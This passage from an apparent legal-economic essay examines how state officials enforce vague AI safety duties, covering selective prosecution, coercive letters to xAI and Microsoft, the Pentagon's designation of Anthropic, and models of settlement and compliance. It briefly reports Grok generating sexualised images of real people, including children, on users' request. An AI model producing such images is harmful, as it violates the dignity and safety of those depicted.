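Heron might instead argue that the state had singled it out. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court made such claims very hard to prove. Federal prosecutors in Los Angeles had charged several black men with selling crack cocaine. The defendants suspected that race had influenced the decision and asked to see the government's files. They offered a list of the 24 crack cases that the local public defender's office had closed in 1991, all with black defendants. The Court held that this was not enough, because a defendant who wants the files must first produce some evidence that prosecutors could have charged similar people of another race and did not. To win, the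 defendant must also prove that the prosecutors meant to discriminate. The Court reasoned that searching the files would take up prosecutors' time and might reveal their strategy. In *United States v. Bass* (2002), it applied the same test to a man facing the death penalty and refused him the government's records on how it chose capital cases.

Chinese applicants met a standard of this kind in 1886, when the Court ruled against San Francisco, which had refused 200 of them permits to run laundries in wooden buildings and granted permits to 80 other applicants in similar conditions. Heron would need a similar comparison, such as a rival that had an equally good filter and that the state had not pursued. It would also need to show that the state chose it for a forbidden reason, such as to punish something its founder had said. The state may sue the largest or best-known company first, which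 is a difficulty for any developer that complains of being singled out, as OpenAI has. *Armstrong* left open whether a defendant still needs a comparison when prosecutors admit a discriminatory purpose.

### Who gains from broad laws

*The Pathological Politics of Criminal Law* (Stuntz 2001) explains why legislatures keep widening this freedom. Legislators win votes by creating crimes and seldom lose support for making them too broad, because they can trust prosecutors to ignore trivial cases. Prosecutors gain because overlapping offences are easier to prove and give them more charges to drop in exchange for a guilty plea. Judges might want narrower laws but have few ways to get them. Stuntz concludes that prosecutors are the system's "real lawmakers" and that readers can learn little from criminal codes about who will go to prison.

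In *What Is and Is Not Pathological in Criminal Law*, Huigens (2002) agreed that prosecutors had gained great power but thought Stuntz had misdiagnosed the problem. Huigens suggested that some broad criminal laws might be harmless statements of public disapproval. In *Reply*, Stuntz (2002) rejected that view but treated the account of prosecutors' power as common ground.

Much of this applies to elected attorneys general, who also gain publicity from cases and leverage from broad statutes. They have a financial motive that ordinary prosecutors mostly lack, because civil settlements bring the state money, whereas prison sentences cost it money. Gibson Dunn reports that Texas obtained $1.375 billion from an internet search company in a 2025 privacy settlement. An attorney general can publicize a settlement like that even if none of the money goes to their own office.

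Stuntz's argument is weaker for new AI statutes because AI developers, unlike people accused of selling crack, have lobbyists, and legislators listen to them. California's legislature narrowed SB 1047 before the governor vetoed it, and Colorado dropped its duty of care before the duty took effect. A developer can also afford to fight a case, which would use up much of a state office's time and budget. The argument fits the older consumer protection statutes better. They are already in force, they cover nearly every business, and no single industry has a strong enough interest in narrowing them. They are also the statutes that attorneys general have mostly used against AI companies so far.

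### Pressure by letter

An official can also press a company without suing it. In January 2026, 35 attorneys general, from states of both parties, the District of Columbia and several territories, wrote to xAI about its chatbot Grok. Users had been asking Grok to alter photographs of real people, including children, to show them undressed or nearly so. The North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition Demanding xAI Stop Creating* (2026) repeated a New York Times estimate that Grok had posted 4.4 million images in nine days and that at least 41 per cent were sexualised images of women. If each of those sexualised images broke a law with a $10,000 penalty, the penalties would total about $18 billion. No one has shown that each of them did, and one state could not claim for them all, but the figure shows how much the total depends on what counts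 as one violation when a product has millions of users.

xAI had already met some of the attorneys general and introduced safeguards, and these appeared to have reduced the number of images. The letter asked how the company would make sure that Grok could no longer produce such images, remove the existing ones, act against the users who had made them, and let X users decide whether Grok could edit their content. The attorneys general acknowledged that other platforms had similar problems but wrote that Grok "merits special attention", as Singer, Chun and colleagues (2026), in *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*, reported. These lawyers, whose article also appeared on Mondaq, noted that most of the states had not announced a formal investigation. They expect attorneys general to use such letters to change companies' behaviour even where they have no clear path to an enforcement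 action.

Vague law played a limited part in this case. Many states had made AI-generated sexual images of children a crime, and a federal law on removing intimate images was due to become enforceable in May. The Oklahoma Attorney General's *Drummond demands xAI take action to protect children, prevent abuse of AI* (2026) quotes the letter's statement that xAI had an "obligation to comply with the law". But the letter also requested steps that no general rule requires, such as letting users switch off AI editing of their posts, and described the requested steps as future "industry benchmarks". Other developers could read the letter as a statement of what 35 officials would consider reasonable. That gives them some of the notice a broad statute lacks, although no legislature or court has approved the standard.

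Missouri's attorney general had made a much weaker demand six months earlier. A non-profit group had asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism, and three of them put Donald Trump last. In a letter to Microsoft, Bailey (2025) suggested that the company's claims about its service might be inaccurate and therefore fall under the state's consumer protection statute. He also hinted that Microsoft could lose its immunity under federal law if its chatbot's answers were biased. He asked for "voluntary compliance" and for all documents about designing the system to suppress or downrank any input. He sent similar letters to Google, OpenAI and Meta.

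Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* pointed out that the request could cover almost every document about training a language model. Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, told Platformer that officials who send such letters often do not need to win in court, because they can use any embarrassing emails they find to demand policy changes. She added that a company's legal rights matter little if it sees more advantage in appeasing politicians. Platformer lists earlier cases in which this may have happened, such as Meta's decision to stop fact-checking political speech after politicians complained, though Meta may have had other reasons.

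### Persuasion and coercion

The Constitution limits such letters when officials use them to suppress speech. Maria Vullo, who regulated insurance in New York, was investigating policies that insurers sold through the National Rifle Association (NRA), some of which broke state law. The NRA alleged that she privately offered to be lenient about one insurer's violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. She also wrote to insurers and banks urging them to reconsider their ties with the NRA. In *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that the NRA's allegations, if true, showed a violation of the First Amendment. Vullo could criticise the NRA and enforce insurance law, but she could not use the threat of enforcement to punish the NRA's advocacy through companies she regulated.

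Officials may therefore persuade but not coerce, and courts have struggled to distinguish the two. Several appeals courts use a test described in a Congressional Research Service report. Judges consider the message's wording and tone, whether the message mentioned bad consequences, whether the recipient saw it as a threat, and whether the official has regulatory power over the recipient. Justice Gorsuch called these factors only "guideposts", according to SCOTUSblog. For him the main question is whether the official's conduct, in context, amounts to a threat intended to punish or suppress speech.

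The Missouri letter comes close to the conduct in *Vullo*. The sender could sue, named the statute, mentioned a possible loss of immunity and objected to a political opinion. Genevieve Lakier, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told Platformer that an attorney general may not use a consumer protection investigation to change how a chatbot ranks a president. The letter to xAI is easier to defend because the Constitution does not protect sexual images of children. xAI would have a better argument about pictures of adults in revealing clothes, which the letter also covered, according to Orrick. If an official pressed Heron to check its users' ages, *Vullo* would help Heron only with proof that the official was trying to suppress speech.

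Winning on the principle also did little for the NRA. When the case returned to the appeals court in 2025, the judges granted Vullo qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless earlier law had clearly forbidden what they did. According to Mealey's *2nd Circuit Reverses Ruling In Free Speech Suit Arising From Insurance Program* (2025), the judges thought the link between enforcing insurance law against another company and violating the NRA's rights was too remote. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in February 2026, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*.

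### Leverage from contracts and grants

The federal government has other ways to put pressure on an organisation. In early 2025 President Trump issued orders against several law firms that had employed or represented his opponents. The orders threatened the security clearances of the firms' lawyers, their access to federal buildings and their clients' government contracts. Paul Weiss promised $40 million of free legal work for agreed causes, and Trump withdrew his order against the firm. Eight other firms made similar deals, which brought the total to about $940 million. Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey sued. All four won in the trial courts by the end of June, and the government appealed.

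The government cancelled about $400 million in research grants to Columbia University, which it accused of failing to protect Jewish students from harassment. In July 2025, Columbia agreed to pay $221 million and change some of its policies, without admitting wrongdoing, and recovered most of its funding. Harvard rejected the government's demands, lost more than $2 billion in grants, and sued. In September, a federal judge ruled that the cuts were unlawful retaliation. The government appealed that ruling as well.

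These disputes differ from the settlement of an alleged violation because the law firms and universities suffered the loss first and had to sue to reverse it. If Heron refuses to settle, the state must sue and prove its case before Heron owes a penalty. The orders against the firms relied mainly on benefits that the government controls, and free legal work would not have remedied any violation. Columbia's case is closer to an ordinary settlement because the government alleged breaches of civil rights law, although that law requires several procedural steps before an agency can withdraw funds.

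The law firms' experience is good evidence for one part of the critics' argument. Nine firms made deals, while all four that fought won at trial level, so a strong legal position was not enough to make most of them fight. But unclear law explains little of the firms' willingness to settle, because judges found the orders plainly unconstitutional and the firms that settled feared losing clients while a case went on.

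The Pentagon used a similar power against an AI developer in 2026. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can keep a supplier's products out of military contracts. Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. In August a federal court in California held that the designation under one law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).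 In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

The two rulings concern different statutes, so both can stand for now. One court saw the Pentagon's action as punishment for a public disagreement, while the other saw it as a security judgement of the kind that courts usually leave to the military. The Pentagon did not have to allege that Anthropic had broken any law. A customer may normally refuse a supplier's terms, and the government's defenders can fairly say that it did so here. But the government also officially labelled Anthropic a security risk, which a private buyer cannot do.

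### Why officials have this freedom

No state could investigate every chatbot. Gibson Dunn reports that Illinois gave its attorney general's office $85.7 million for the 2026 fiscal year, a 22 per cent increase. That budget has to cover much more than consumer cases, and suing one prominent developer and letting the others learn from it may be the best use of the money. A law that required officials to pursue every violation would not make Heron safer either, because the state would have to bring all 20,000 counts.

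Discretion also lets officials be lenient. An official can give Heron a month to fix its filter, or drop the matter after learning that a small company made an honest mistake. The letter to xAI was in some ways lenient, since the attorneys general asked for information when some of them might have sued. But an official who can choose leniency can also threaten to withhold it. Hayes's prosecutor could describe five years as a concession only because he was able to seek life in prison.

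Defenders add that voters can remove an attorney general who abuses this freedom, but elections are a better check on public decisions than on private ones. North Carolina's Democratic attorney general and Utah's Republican one both signed the letter to xAI, and voters in each state can judge them for it. Voters will rarely hear how many violations an official threatened to count in a meeting with a company's lawyers. Even if they do, they may not object if the company is unpopular and based in another state. The *Bordenkircher* majority acknowledged that prosecutors could abuse their discretion and pointed to proposed guidelines for controlling it, but did not require any state to adopt them.

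## Why a defendant with a good case may still settle

The third step of the critics' argument is that winning in court costs too much, so even a developer with a good defence has reason to worry about officials' freedom to choose their targets. Klerman and Lee's *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* traces economists' standard model of the choice between settlement and trial to work by William Landes, Richard Posner and J. P. Gould in the early 1970s. The model supports the critics' argument when the two sides roughly agree about who would win, but it can contradict the argument when they disagree.

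### What each side would accept

Suppose a state sues Osprey, a hypothetical developer much larger than Heron, because its chatbot gave teenagers risky advice. The state alleges one million violations, each carrying a $2,500 penalty, so Osprey's exposure, *L*, is $2.5 billion. Both sides estimate Osprey's chance of losing, *p*, at 10 per cent. The expected penalty is *pL*, or $250 million, which is what Osprey would owe on average over many identical trials.

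A trial would also cost the state $10 million and Osprey $50 million. Osprey would lose another $200 million during the case because investors would delay its next financing round, some customers would switch to rivals, and its managers would spend months preparing evidence. A state that cared only about money would accept any settlement above what it expected to gain from a trial, and Osprey would pay any amount below what it expected to lose from one.

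- The state's minimum is *pL* minus its trial cost: $250 million − $10 million = $240 million.
- Osprey's maximum is *pL* plus its trial cost and collateral losses: $250 million + $50 million + $200 million = $500 million.

Any payment in this bargaining range leaves both sides better off than a trial would. If they settle at the midpoint, Osprey pays $370 million, although it had a 90 per cent chance of owing nothing at trial.

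Half of Osprey's maximum does not depend on *p*. Even if Osprey were certain to win, the trial would cost it $250 million, so it would save $50 million by settling for $200 million.

Most of that sum is collateral loss, which is the hardest figure to estimate. Only losses that a settlement would prevent belong in the calculation. Investors may have already left when the state announced its investigation, and customers may treat a settlement as an admission of guilt. If Osprey would lose $150 million of the $200 million either way, the most it would pay to settle falls to $350 million. Osprey will also offer less cash if the state wants costly promises, such as age checks that would drive away paying customers.

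Suppose the legislature had capped the total penalty at $10 million. The expected penalty would fall to $1 million and the least the state would accept to minus $9 million, so the state would lose money by going to trial. But the most Osprey would pay to avoid a trial would fall only by about half, to $251 million, because the cap doesn't reduce legal fees or the losses from nervous investors and distracted managers.

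A cap could help Osprey more than this if Osprey doubted that the state would go to trial. *Economic Theories of Settlement Bargaining* (Daughety and Reinganum 2005) describes a model in which a threat to sue is credible only if the plaintiff expects to recover at least its trial costs. A private plaintiff who expected to win $1 million and spend $10 million would probably be bluffing. An attorney general might not be bluffing, because attorneys general have public budgets and may want an injunction or a ruling more than the money.

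### When the two sides disagree

A vague duty gives the two sides more room to disagree about *p*, and disagreement can prevent a settlement. Suppose the state puts Osprey's chance of losing at 30 per cent and Osprey puts it at 5 per cent. The least the state will accept rises to $740 million, and the most Osprey will pay falls to $375 million. No payment satisfies both, so they go to trial. The main objection to the critics' third step is that vague laws, if they make predictions diverge, should produce more trials and more rulings.

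In general, the sides can settle only if the gap between their estimates, multiplied by the exposure, is no more than the total they would save by avoiding a trial. Osprey and the state would save $260 million, which is 10.4 per cent of the $2.5 billion exposure, so they can settle if the state's estimate is no more than 10.4 percentage points above Osprey's. If the exposure were $500 million, the gap could be up to 52 points. A larger exposure therefore makes settlements more expensive and, when the sides disagree, harder to reach. Klerman and Lee cite Leandra Lederman's study of tax disputes, which found that cases with more money at stake were more likely to go to trial.

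*The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Priest and Klein, 1984) uses the same condition to explain which disputes reach trial. Disputes about chatbot filters, for example, can be arranged along a line from the most careful company to the least careful. The law sets a boundary on the line, and companies on the careless side of it lose. In their model, both sides know where the boundary is, but each makes its own error in judging where the company stands.

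These errors have the largest effect near the boundary. Suppose the state places Osprey exactly on the boundary and so puts its chance of losing at 50 per cent. Osprey thinks it was more careful than that by one standard deviation (the typical size of the errors) and puts the chance at 16 per cent. The 34-point gap is worth $850 million in this case, far more than the $260 million the two sides would save by settling, so they go to trial.

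Now suppose both sides place Osprey two standard deviations further towards the careful end. The state then puts its chance of winning at 2.2 per cent, and Osprey puts the state's chance at 0.1 per cent. They disagree as much as before about how careful Osprey was, but hardly at all about who would win, so they can settle. Osprey would pay between $45 million and about $252 million, although both sides think Osprey would almost certainly win at trial.

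Priest and Klein are best known for predicting that plaintiffs will win about half of all trials, whatever the law requires, if both sides have equal stakes and predict outcomes accurately. Klerman and Lee report that most later models and most data do not support this. The underlying model has done somewhat better, fitting four of the six types of case examined in Siegelman and Waldfogel's *Toward a taxonomy of disputes* (1999). The broader claim that cases reaching trial are not a random sample of all disputes has strong support. A run of verdicts for or against AI developers would therefore be weak evidence of how the settled cases would have ended.

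Later models drop the assumption that both sides are equally well informed. Osprey has seen its own safety tests and internal emails, and at first the state has not. Suppose the state makes a single demand of $400 million. Osprey accepts if it knows its chance of losing is at least 6 per cent, since a trial would then cost it $400 million or more on average. At 3 per cent, a trial would cost it $325 million on average, so it refuses. In this model the companies with the best defences go to trial, which is the opposite of what the critics fear. But the result depends on the size of the demand. Even a company that was certain to win would pay if the state asked for $240 million.

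The evidence from ordinary lawsuits gives the critics limited support. Klerman and Lee think the best test may be a study of medical malpractice by David Studdert and Michelle Mello, who asked experts to review files from both settled and tried claims. Trials resolved 23 per cent of the claims in which the experts found no medical error, but only 10 per cent of those in which they found one. Defendants with good cases were thus more likely to go to trial, although more than three quarters of the claims without an error still ended without one. Klerman, Lee and Eric Helland also studied New York City cases in which the plaintiffs' lawyers took a share of the proceeds. Average settlements there almost equalled the average trial award multiplied by the plaintiffs' chance of winning, which gives little sign that defendants paid a large premium to avoid trial. However, none of these cases involved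 a per-violation penalty running into billions, or a defendant whose investors were watching.

### One trial for everything

A company may pay more to settle than the model predicts if it is risk-averse, meaning that it would give up some money on average to avoid the chance of a very large loss. Suppose Osprey could face either one trial with a 10 per cent chance of losing $2.5 billion, or 100 trials with independent results, each with a 10 per cent chance of losing $25 million. The expected penalty is $250 million either way. The total from the 100 trials will nearly always fall between $100 million and $400 million, which Osprey can plan for. A risk-averse company would pay more to avoid the single trial, where it would lose either nothing or $2.5 billion, than to avoid the 100 smaller ones.

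Richard Posner, one of the economists behind the settlement model, later stated this concern in a well-known opinion as a judge on the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The case, *Matter of Rhone-Poulenc Rorer Inc.* (1995), was a nationwide class action, a suit in which a few plaintiffs represent many. Haemophiliacs who had caught HIV from blood products were suing the manufacturers. They presented evidence that 2,000 haemophiliacs had died of AIDS and that at least half of the remaining 20,000 in the United States might be infected. The manufacturers had won 12 of the 13 individual cases that had reached judgment, but the trial judge planned to let one jury decide for the whole class whether the manufacturers had been negligent.

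The appeals court cancelled this plan by two votes to one. Posner wrote that it would let one jury "hold the fate of an industry in the palm of its hand", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ruling Bars HIV-Infected Hemophiliacs From Suit*. He thought the manufacturers would face intense pressure to settle claims they would probably defeat one at a time. An earlier judge, Henry Friendly, had called such settlements "blackmail settlements". Posner also objected that the states' negligence laws differed and that later juries might have to re-examine the first jury's findings.

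Critics have attacked both the facts and the reasoning. Uustal (1997), in *In the Matter of Rhone-Poulenc Rorer*, reports that Judge Rovner, who dissented, did not accept that the plan would prompt a settlement, and adds that the first 13 cases might not be representative. Klerman, in *Posner and Class Actions*, explains why. A defendant with more to lose than any single plaintiff will settle the cases it expects to lose and try the ones it expects to win. Lawyers for the haemophiliacs told Klerman that the manufacturers had done this, for example by settling cases that involved young children. If so, Posner may have been wrong to infer from the manufacturers' 12 victories that the class's claims were weak.

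*We're Scared to Death* (Silver, 2003) distinguishes four versions of the blackmail charge and rejects them all. Silver argues that nobody has shown that risk aversion drives defendants' decisions, or explained when pressure to settle becomes wrongful. The second objection is hard to answer, because any lawsuit with a real chance of success puts pressure on the defendant. If Osprey did endanger a million teenagers, the penalty is meant to make it face the prospect of a huge judgment.

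Klerman's answer to the critics is more convincing on risk aversion. Investors who own shares in many companies may not mind if one company takes a gamble with good odds. But managers decide whether to settle, and they could lose their jobs and reputations if the gamble fails. The same reasoning should apply to an AI company whose founder has most of their wealth in it.

Limited assets, however, reduce the pressure to settle. A start-up worth $400 million cannot pay $2.5 billion, so a 10 per cent chance of losing the case costs its owners about $40 million on average instead of $250 million. Owners who cared only about average losses would therefore pay less to settle than they would if the company could pay in full.

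Another critic, Warren Schwartz, argued that an inflated settlement merely moves money from the defendant to the plaintiffs and leaves society no worse off. Klerman replies that the prospect of such settlements can lead other companies to do more than the law requires or raise their prices.

*Rhone-Poulenc* concerned private plaintiffs, but an attorney general's suit can also put a million alleged violations before one court. The state does not need a judge's permission to sue on behalf of a class, so Osprey would have no early class ruling to appeal. Class action defendants have been able to seek review of class orders before trial since 1998, when the federal rules changed, largely because of Posner's decision. Klerman thinks these early appeals also help to produce precedents, because most class actions would otherwise settle before reaching an appeals court.

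A defendant with a strong case against each of several plaintiffs may still lose to one of them. If eight states sue Osprey separately and it has a 10 per cent chance of losing each case, its chance of losing at least one is 57 per cent, assuming the results are independent. They would not be fully independent, because the states would rely on much of the same evidence. Even so, Osprey would have to pay for eight defences, and one state's victory could help the other seven. A court will sometimes bar a defendant from rearguing a point it lost to another plaintiff, but a defendant's win does not stop plaintiffs who took no part in that case from arguing the point again. Settling with one state would not end the other states' lawsuits, so a company may pay extra for a joint settlement like the one that 51 attorneys general proposed to Meta.

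### Officials and developers who want more than money

The model treats the state as wanting as much money as possible. Lemos and Minzner (2014), in *For-Profit Public Enforcement*, argue that public officials often have reasons of their own to seek large sums, although scholars have traditionally assumed the opposite about officials, who earn the same salary whether they win or lose. Many state agencies keep some of the money they recover. Officials who want publicity also favour money, because the public understands a record penalty more easily than the value of an injunction. The Massachusetts attorney general reported more than $400 million in recoveries and savings in the 2011 fiscal year on a budget of $37 million, and called the ratio a "return on investment".

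Lemos and Minzner expect these incentives to make officials bring more cases, care less about remedies other than money, and compete for the most lucrative defendants. They don't think this is always bad, since an agency that does too little might need the encouragement. The incentives are more worrying when the maximum penalty far exceeds the harm, as it can when a state counts every message as a separate violation.

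The state's minimum in a real negotiation may therefore be far from the $240 million in Osprey's case. An official who wanted a record settlement might refuse $400 million because a neighbouring state had obtained $450 million from a similar company. Another might take $50 million and a promise to check users' ages, especially if an election were near and a defeat in court would be embarrassing. Developers can estimate their own costs better than they can guess what an official wants, which makes it harder to know when an offer is good enough for the official to accept.

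A developer may also consider how a ruling would affect later suits. Suppose a ruling for Osprey would save it $500 million in those suits, while a ruling against it would cost it another $1 billion. With a 90 per cent chance of winning, Osprey would expect to gain $350 million in later suits by going to trial (90 per cent of $500 million minus 10 per cent of $1 billion). That lowers the most it would pay to settle from $500 million to $150 million, which is less than the state would accept, so the case goes to trial. A rich company that expects many similar suits has the strongest reason to fight. Some developers do go to court, as xAI did against Colorado and Anthropic did against the Pentagon, although neither was defending itself against a demand for penalties.

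But rivals benefit from a favourable precedent without paying for it, so each developer has less reason to litigate than the industry as a whole. The state can also avoid an unfavourable precedent by lowering its demand when a case is going badly for it. Osprey might then have to refuse a very cheap settlement to get the ruling it wanted.

### Separating vagueness from exposure

Critics often complain about unclear duties and huge penalties together. The model can separate their effects. Suppose Osprey would have a 1 per cent chance of losing under a clear duty, because a court might misread the evidence, and a 10 per cent chance under a vague one.

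| Duty | Exposure | State's minimum | Osprey's maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | $10 million | −$9.9 million | $250.1 million |
| Vague | $10 million | −$9 million | $251 million |
| Clear | $2.5 billion | $15 million | $275 million |
| Vague | $2.5 billion | $240 million | $500 million |

A vague duty with a small exposure adds less than $1 million to the most Osprey would pay to settle. A clear duty with a large exposure adds about $25 million. A vague duty with a large exposure adds about $250 million, because the expected penalty is the chance of losing multiplied by the exposure. The remaining $250 million in every row comes from the cost of a trial and the collateral losses, and Osprey would face most of that under any law. Osprey could also have a 10 per cent chance of losing under a clear duty if witnesses disagreed about what it had done.

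Vagueness raises the payment only if Osprey becomes less confident of winning. If the wording were so unclear that both sides thought Osprey had an even chance of winning, the bargaining range would run from $1.24 billion to $1.5 billion. If each side read the wording in its own favour, they would probably go to trial. The critics' argument therefore holds only if both sides share the doubt, or if their costs are so high that they would settle despite disagreeing.

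A vague duty can also make a case more expensive to defend. American judges dispose of many cases by ruling on motions, so Klerman and Lee put the settlement rate nearer two thirds. Priest and Klein had put it at about 99 per cent because only about 1 per cent of cases reached trial. If the law required Osprey to report incidents within 72 hours and nobody disputed the dates, a judge could decide the case on the documents, and Osprey would spend only a small part of the $50 million. A dispute about reasonable care usually needs expert evidence, and Osprey would have to pay for much of that before it had a chance to win.

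People may also dislike not knowing the odds, apart from disliking the risk itself. Suppose three lawyers put Osprey's chance of losing at 2, 10 and 18 per cent. The average is 10 per cent, but cautious directors might plan for 18, which would raise the most they would pay from $500 million to $700 million. The legal scholars Segal and Stein argue that criminal defendants facing a jury react this way, while prosecutors, who care about their overall conviction rate, do not. Prosecutors can exploit the difference to obtain harsh plea bargains. Bellin, in *Plea Bargaining's Uncertainty Problem*, also treats uncertainty as a harm of plea bargaining, separate from excessive punishment. Both arguments concern people accused of crimes, who usually face one case and could go to prison. A developer with dozens of lawsuits can rely on averages much as a prosecutor does, so any such effect is probably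 strongest for a small company facing its first case.

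## How uncertainty about a legal standard changes what developers do

Developers decide how much to spend on safety long before anyone sues them. The last step of the critics' argument is that developers who cannot tell what the law requires will spend too much or give up useful products. In economic theory, an unclear standard can have these effects, but it can also lead a company to spend too little.

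The standard model comes from Craswell and Calfee's *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards* (1984) and their more mathematical 1986 article. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell 1985), issued by the FTC's economics bureau, sets out an earlier version of the equations.

### Too much care or too little

In the model, extra care reduces the expected harm, so a company would owe less if it lost in court, and it also makes the company less likely to lose. Uncertainty weakens the incentive to reduce harm, because a company that might escape liability anyway does not gain the full value of the reduction. But uncertainty also means that each extra dollar spent on care slightly raises the chance of owing nothing, even for a company that has already taken enough care.

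Suppose Heron, the company with the homework chatbot, spends *x* million dollars on care. Let *G* be the chance that a court would find this enough, *g* how much another $1 million would raise that chance, *h* the expected harm in millions of dollars, and *r* how much another $1 million would reduce that harm. If the state punishes every breach by making Heron pay for all the harm, Heron's expected cost is *x* + (1 − *G*)*h*. Another $1 million of care saves Heron about *gh* + (1 − *G*)*r*, while society gains *r*. Heron's incentive to add care is therefore too strong when *gh* is greater than *Gr*, and too weak when it is smaller.

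Now suppose the expected harm is 100/(1 + *x*) million dollars, where *x* is the amount Heron spends on care, in millions. The expected harm is $100 million with no care and $10 million with $9 million of care. Spending $9 million is best for society because each extra dollar prevents more than a dollar of harm up to that point and less than a dollar beyond it. If the law clearly required $9 million, Heron would spend exactly that.

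If Heron knows only that the court's standard is equally likely to lie anywhere from $6 million to $12 million, it will spend $12 million. At $9 million, it has an even chance of losing. Spending another $1 million would cut its chance of facing a $10 million bill by about 17 percentage points, which is worth about $1.7 million, and would also reduce the bill. For the same reason, Heron gains by spending more until it reaches $12 million, where it is certain to meet the standard.

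If the standard could lie anywhere from zero to $18 million, spending another $1 million would raise Heron's chance of meeting it by less than 6 percentage points. The two effects then almost cancel, and Heron spends about $9.3 million. So a vaguer standard does not always lead developers to take more care.

Weak enforcement changes the result more. Suppose the standard again lies between $6 million and $12 million, but the state punishes only 30 per cent of breaches. Heron could still avoid any risk of punishment by spending $12 million. But its cheapest choice is to spend about $4.5 million, which is certain to fall below the standard, and accept a 30 per cent chance of an $18.3 million bill. Its total cost would then average about $10 million.

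| Possible standards ($ million) | Breaches punished | Heron's spending on care | Remaining harm | Care plus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | None | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Exactly 9 | All | 9 | 10 | 19 |
| Exactly 9 | 30% | 9 | 10 | 19 |
| 6 to 12 | All | 12 | 7.7 | 19.7 |
| 0 to 18 | All | 9.3 | 9.7 | 19.0 |
| 6 to 12 | 30% | 4.5 | 18.3 | 22.7 |

Weak enforcement does more harm when the standard is also vague. If the standard clearly required spending $9 million, and the chance of punishment were the same 30 per cent, Heron would comply, because even its cheapest breach would cost $10 million on average. When the standard is vague, the cost of being certain to comply rises to $12 million, and Heron no longer tries to be certain.

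Heron's choice also depends on the enforcement rate. With standards between $6 million and $12 million, its spending jumps from about $4.7 million to $7.3 million once the state punishes about 32 per cent of breaches. Spending reaches the best level at about 46 per cent and the full $12 million at about 78 per cent. Nobody knows the real rate for AI developers, or how they estimate it, so we cannot use the model to predict whether a duty of reasonable care would raise or lower their spending.

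Calfee and Craswell found that companies tend to take too much care in one important case, when courts err equally often on the strict and lenient sides. The main exception is when the best level of care leaves very little expected harm. Expected liability is then small, so companies gain little by taking extra care to escape it.

The model also undermines economists' common advice to compensate for catching only 30 per cent of offenders by multiplying the penalty by 3.3. In Heron's case, that multiplier would have the same effect as punishing every breach, and Heron would spend $12 million. A penalty of about one and a half times the harm would be enough to make it spend $9 million.

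### What a losing company has to pay for

The result depends on the assumption that Heron pays for all the harm if it loses, including harm that would have happened even with proper care. *Legal Error*, an encyclopedia entry by Schwartz (1998), describes an objection by Mark Grady and Marcel Kahan, who assume that a careless defendant owes only for the harm that proper care would have prevented.

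Kahan's example is a cricket ground that needs a fence. Suppose the best height is ten feet, but every court mistakenly requires eleven. If the owner is liable only for injuries that an eleven-foot fence would have prevented, then with a ten-foot fence he pays only for injuries from balls that pass between ten and eleven feet. Ten feet is the best height because the extra foot would cost more than those injuries, so the owner builds a ten-foot fence and pays for the occasional injury. On this view, courts' mistakes can produce too little care but never too much. If Heron had to pay only for preventable harm, and its standard lay between $6 million and $12 million, it would spend about $7.6 million instead of $12 million.

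Schwartz finds the objection persuasive in principle but thinks courts often ignore the distinction when they cannot tell which injuries care would have prevented. A court can work out whether a ball would have cleared a fence, but it would struggle to say whether a better filter would have stopped Heron's chatbot from giving a teenager bad dieting advice.

Civil penalties raise a different problem because they need not match any harm. In the example with standards from zero to $18 million, doubling the penalty would raise Heron's spending from $9.3 million to $13.5 million, and quadrupling it would raise spending to $18 million, twice the best level. An official who can count each message as a separate violation can therefore turn a vague duty that does little damage into a very damaging one. Calfee and Craswell add that a company that dislikes risk will take even more care.

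Schwartz describes another reason for extra care, which is that a plaintiff who is unlikely to win may not sue. Osprey, the large developer in the settlement example, stood to lose $250 million even from a trial it won, so it would pay a lot for safety measures that persuaded the state not to sue. But this works only if officials choose whom to sue partly by how careless a company looks. If they sue the best-known company whatever its record, extra care gives less protection and the incentive to overcomply weakens. The critics' complaint about arbitrary enforcement is therefore in some tension with their complaint about excessive care. In *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, greater legal uncertainty makes companies worse off when larger departures from the law attract more enforcement or heavier penalties. Uncertainty about penalties that comes from legally irrelevant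 factors makes no difference to them.

Some decisions are also all-or-nothing. Suppose an age check costs Heron $6 million and the fine for not having one is $10 million. Under a clear law that the state always enforces, Heron installs the check. If courts make mistakes and would fine Heron 30 per cent of the time with the check and 70 per cent without it, the check reduces the average fine by only $4 million, so Heron doesn't install it. Schwartz explains that in models of this kind legal mistakes can only reduce compliance, since a company cannot do slightly more than the law requires.

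### Withdrawal and paperwork

A company can also respond by dropping the product. Suppose Heron earns $11 million from tutoring teenagers, before the cost of care, and the service is worth $30 million in total to Heron and its users. If the standard clearly requires $9 million of care, Heron makes a $2 million profit and continues. If the standard could be anywhere between $6 million and $12 million and enforcement is certain, Heron's cheapest option costs $12 million, so it closes the service. This is a chilling effect, in which a company abandons lawful conduct for fear of legal trouble. Society loses $30 million of benefits and saves $19 million of care and harm, a net loss of $11 million, compared with the extra $0.7 million in the table.

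But withdrawal isn't always a loss. If the service were worth only $15 million in total, society would be better off without it, since care and harm together cost $19 million. Heron would still offer it under the clear standard, because it pays only for the care and its users bear the remaining $10 million of harm. Whether a withdrawal is overcompliance depends on what the product was worth to people other than its developer, which outsiders can seldom measure.

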